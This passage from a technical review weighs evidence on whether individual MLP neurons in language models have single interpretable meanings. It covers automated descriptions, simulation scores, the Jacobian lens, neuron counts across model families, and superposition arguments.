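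The descriptions are a step towards that. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and described when it fires. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95 percent accuracy when the alternative was random text. That is far above the median of 0.53 that Paulo and colleagues had reported for the most active neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. But they used different descriptions, a different model and a different selection of examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the neurons.

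Random text is also an easy contrast here, as it was for the "bank" feature. A judge could use any of the descriptions "Colorado", "the western United States" or "American place names" to separate the neuron's passages from random ones, so a high score doesn't show which description is correct. The judge would also need passages about Utah to determine that.

A judge can also score well on such a test but predict poorly on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95 percent of the passages that activate it and 95 percent of those that don't. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but would also wrongly pick 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 percent of its picks would be correct. That share could be much higher if most of the judge's errors are missed firings rather than false alarms,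 but overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

Simulation is a more demanding test because it does not depend on a choice of contrasting texts in the same way. The researchers remove the neuron, which damages the model's predictions, then put back activations that a model has guessed token by token from the description. They score how much of the damage this repairs, as a share of the most that could be repaired:

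recovered = (loss without neuron − loss with simulation) / (loss without neuron − best achievable loss)

Suppose the loss on some passages is 2.00 with the neuron and 2.10 without it, and the best achievable loss is 2.02. The restorable damage is then 0.08. Tigges and colleagues' average result of 73 percent would repair about 0.058, or 58 percent of the total damage, and bring the loss down to roughly 2.042. Measuring against the best achievable loss therefore makes the result look somewhat better, but a vague description would not get close to 73 percent. This score gives more weight to the activations that affect the model's predictions, whereas the correlation scores from 2023 treated every activation alike.

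In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what neurons respond to most, but the test could not reveal a second meaning. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, someone who knew only about Colorado could exceed the corpus maximum with enough references to Colorado, and would never learn about the tornadoes.

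The 73 percent applies to strong activations, and most of the neurons' influence came from the top 3 percent of their activations and the bottom 3 percent, where they are most negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski had found the same division, with neurons matching transcoder features on their strongest examples but falling behind on the full range. The two groups disagree less about the data than about whether weak activations deserve attention. Tigges and colleagues argue reasonably that they mostly don't, at least for explaining what the model does. But if someone wants to use a neuron to detect a concept, a weak activation on the wrong subject is still a false alarm.

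### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by starting from a neuron's output. They ask what the vector it adds to the residual stream means to the rest of the model. To answer this, they use Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates the concepts a vector represents. It does this by averaging, over many positions in a text, how a small change at one layer affects what comes later.

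In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This figure describes single occasions, so it doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning across all inputs. For example, a neuron might fire on ten unrelated kinds of text, adding "John" when its activation is negative and "river" when it is positive. It would never count among the 1 percent, because it adds only one concept each time, but it would have two meanings judged by its output and ten judged by its input.

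The real "John" neuron also shows that a single output meaning can be superficial, since the two facts it helps with share only a name. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John, so reading outputs recovers something that the usual method misses, though in this case it is only a word.

In its October 2026 update, Anthropic reported that some text positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the lens's average, and described an improved lens that mostly discards them. A noisy reading could hide a second concept or suggest one that isn't there, so the 1 percent figure is an estimate that depends on this tool.

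Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to switch off many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. If this is right, individual neurons can be interpretable even when a fact, such as who wrote a particular book, is spread over a group of them.

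### More neurons in larger models

On 28 November, inneratom-ai published a reply on how large such groups get. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, whereas Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in one model. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons it needed on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 percent.

In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

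| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody could read 286,000 neurons for one token, even with a perfect label on each. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for verb agreement, but their circuit had to preserve one preference between two verb forms, while these sets have to preserve all of the model's predictions. Part of the increase with model size may come from how inneratom-ai set the budget. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a budget of 2.9 percent of the loss is smaller for them. It is 0.058 if the loss is 2.0 and 0.087 if the loss is 3.0. A smaller budget requires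 more neurons. I doubt this accounts for a twentyfold rise, but repeating the test with a fixed absolute budget would settle it.

The count qualifies the sparsity result but doesn't contradict the 90 percent estimate, because it doesn't measure how many jobs each neuron has. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one shared expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the share kept under their rule rose from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent. (These figures fit a shared expert of 512 neurons per layer, since 320 + 512 is 18 percent of 4,096 + 512.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same budget.

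Splitting a model into experts may also make its neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert mostly numbers, the neurons in that expert will fire mostly on numbers, even if they would also fire on other input. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens among those the router sent to their expert. When they grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The effect may be weaker in the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, but inneratom-ai has not run this check there.

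### Texts that nobody tested

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different objection and argues that all such results depend on the texts the researchers used. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and a description that works on ordinary text is not enough for that. The post suggests testing the description on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, odd tokens known to make models misbehave, developers' system prompts, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

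The study of BERT is a reason to take this objection seriously, because the apparent meaning of an entry changed from one collection of texts to the next. Those entries weren't neurons, and the 10 billion tokens that Tigges and colleagues searched are far more varied than any of the collections in that study. But a mode that appears only under unusual instructions could easily be absent from those tokens. The objection also applies to SAEs, and might be more serious for them, because unfamiliar text can change which features the SAE activates as well as what the model does.

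A more basic test from the same post is whether a researcher can learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from the prompt. A neuron that fires on Colorado in a passage about Colorado fails this test, no matter how good its description is. The "John" neuron does a little better, because the word it promotes is not in the question about the fourth Gospel.

### Where superposition might be

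Even if most neurons have one job, the model may still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that typical transformers store extra features along nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not among the MLP neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

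One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the hidden layers do. Twelve MLP layers of the size in Shazeer's baseline model have 36,864 neurons in total, and all of them write to the same 768 entries. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap, whereas each neuron has its own entry in its hidden layer.

Linsefors also thinks that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. When directions overlap, reading one property picks up a little of the others. If the neurons that read these properties were also shared among unrelated properties, they would pass these errors on to later layers and add new ones. A network could use some of its capacity to correct errors, but she doubts that this would be worthwhile. Her remaining evidence comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights down into subcomponents.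 It found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons, while superposition among neurons would lead one to expect more.

Not everyone agrees that most neurons have one main job. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still started from the assumption that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, depending on the context. They do agree with Linsefors that overlap in the residual stream causes problems. Two units that never work together can appear strongly connected simply because both use the same crowded vector. Reading circuits from the weights alone would therefore turn up many false connections, even if every neuron had a perfect label.

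Linsefors's argument also doesn't imply that each neuron has one meaning, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Her argument does suggest that dictionaries should be most useful on the residual stream. That would fit the finding that transcoders for MLP layers often just copy neurons.

### No matching test for features

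None of these headline figures can be compared with an equivalent figure for SAE features from the same model. Cammarata's audit covers neuron poles, and Tigges and colleagues' baselines use random directions. Random baselines can show whether neurons are better than arbitrary units, but not whether they are better than learned ones such as SAE features.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is Cammarata's claim, reported by 高, that features from an SAE responded several times more broadly than the network's own neurons. Breadth is a poor measure of closeness to a concept, since a unit for legal language should respond more broadly than one for the word "pursuant". The claim also seems to conflict with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that a transcoder feature copied from a neuron typically fires about a third as often as the neuron, although they studied a different model and a different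 kind of dictionary.

In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap did compare neurons with trained tools, but they measured how useful the neurons were. Neurons they chose without labelled examples detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. A neuron could do well on both tasks and still have several meanings.

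A fair test would give the same agents SAE features from the same layer, let them run the same experiments, and score the descriptions of neurons and features against texts chosen to nearly match them. It would also have to allow the same rise in loss for both, because an SAE that uses a few dozen features per token may be discarding information that several hundred neurons retain. The features' scores could also improve, since the model that described them for Paulo and colleagues wrote each description in one attempt and couldn't test its guesses.
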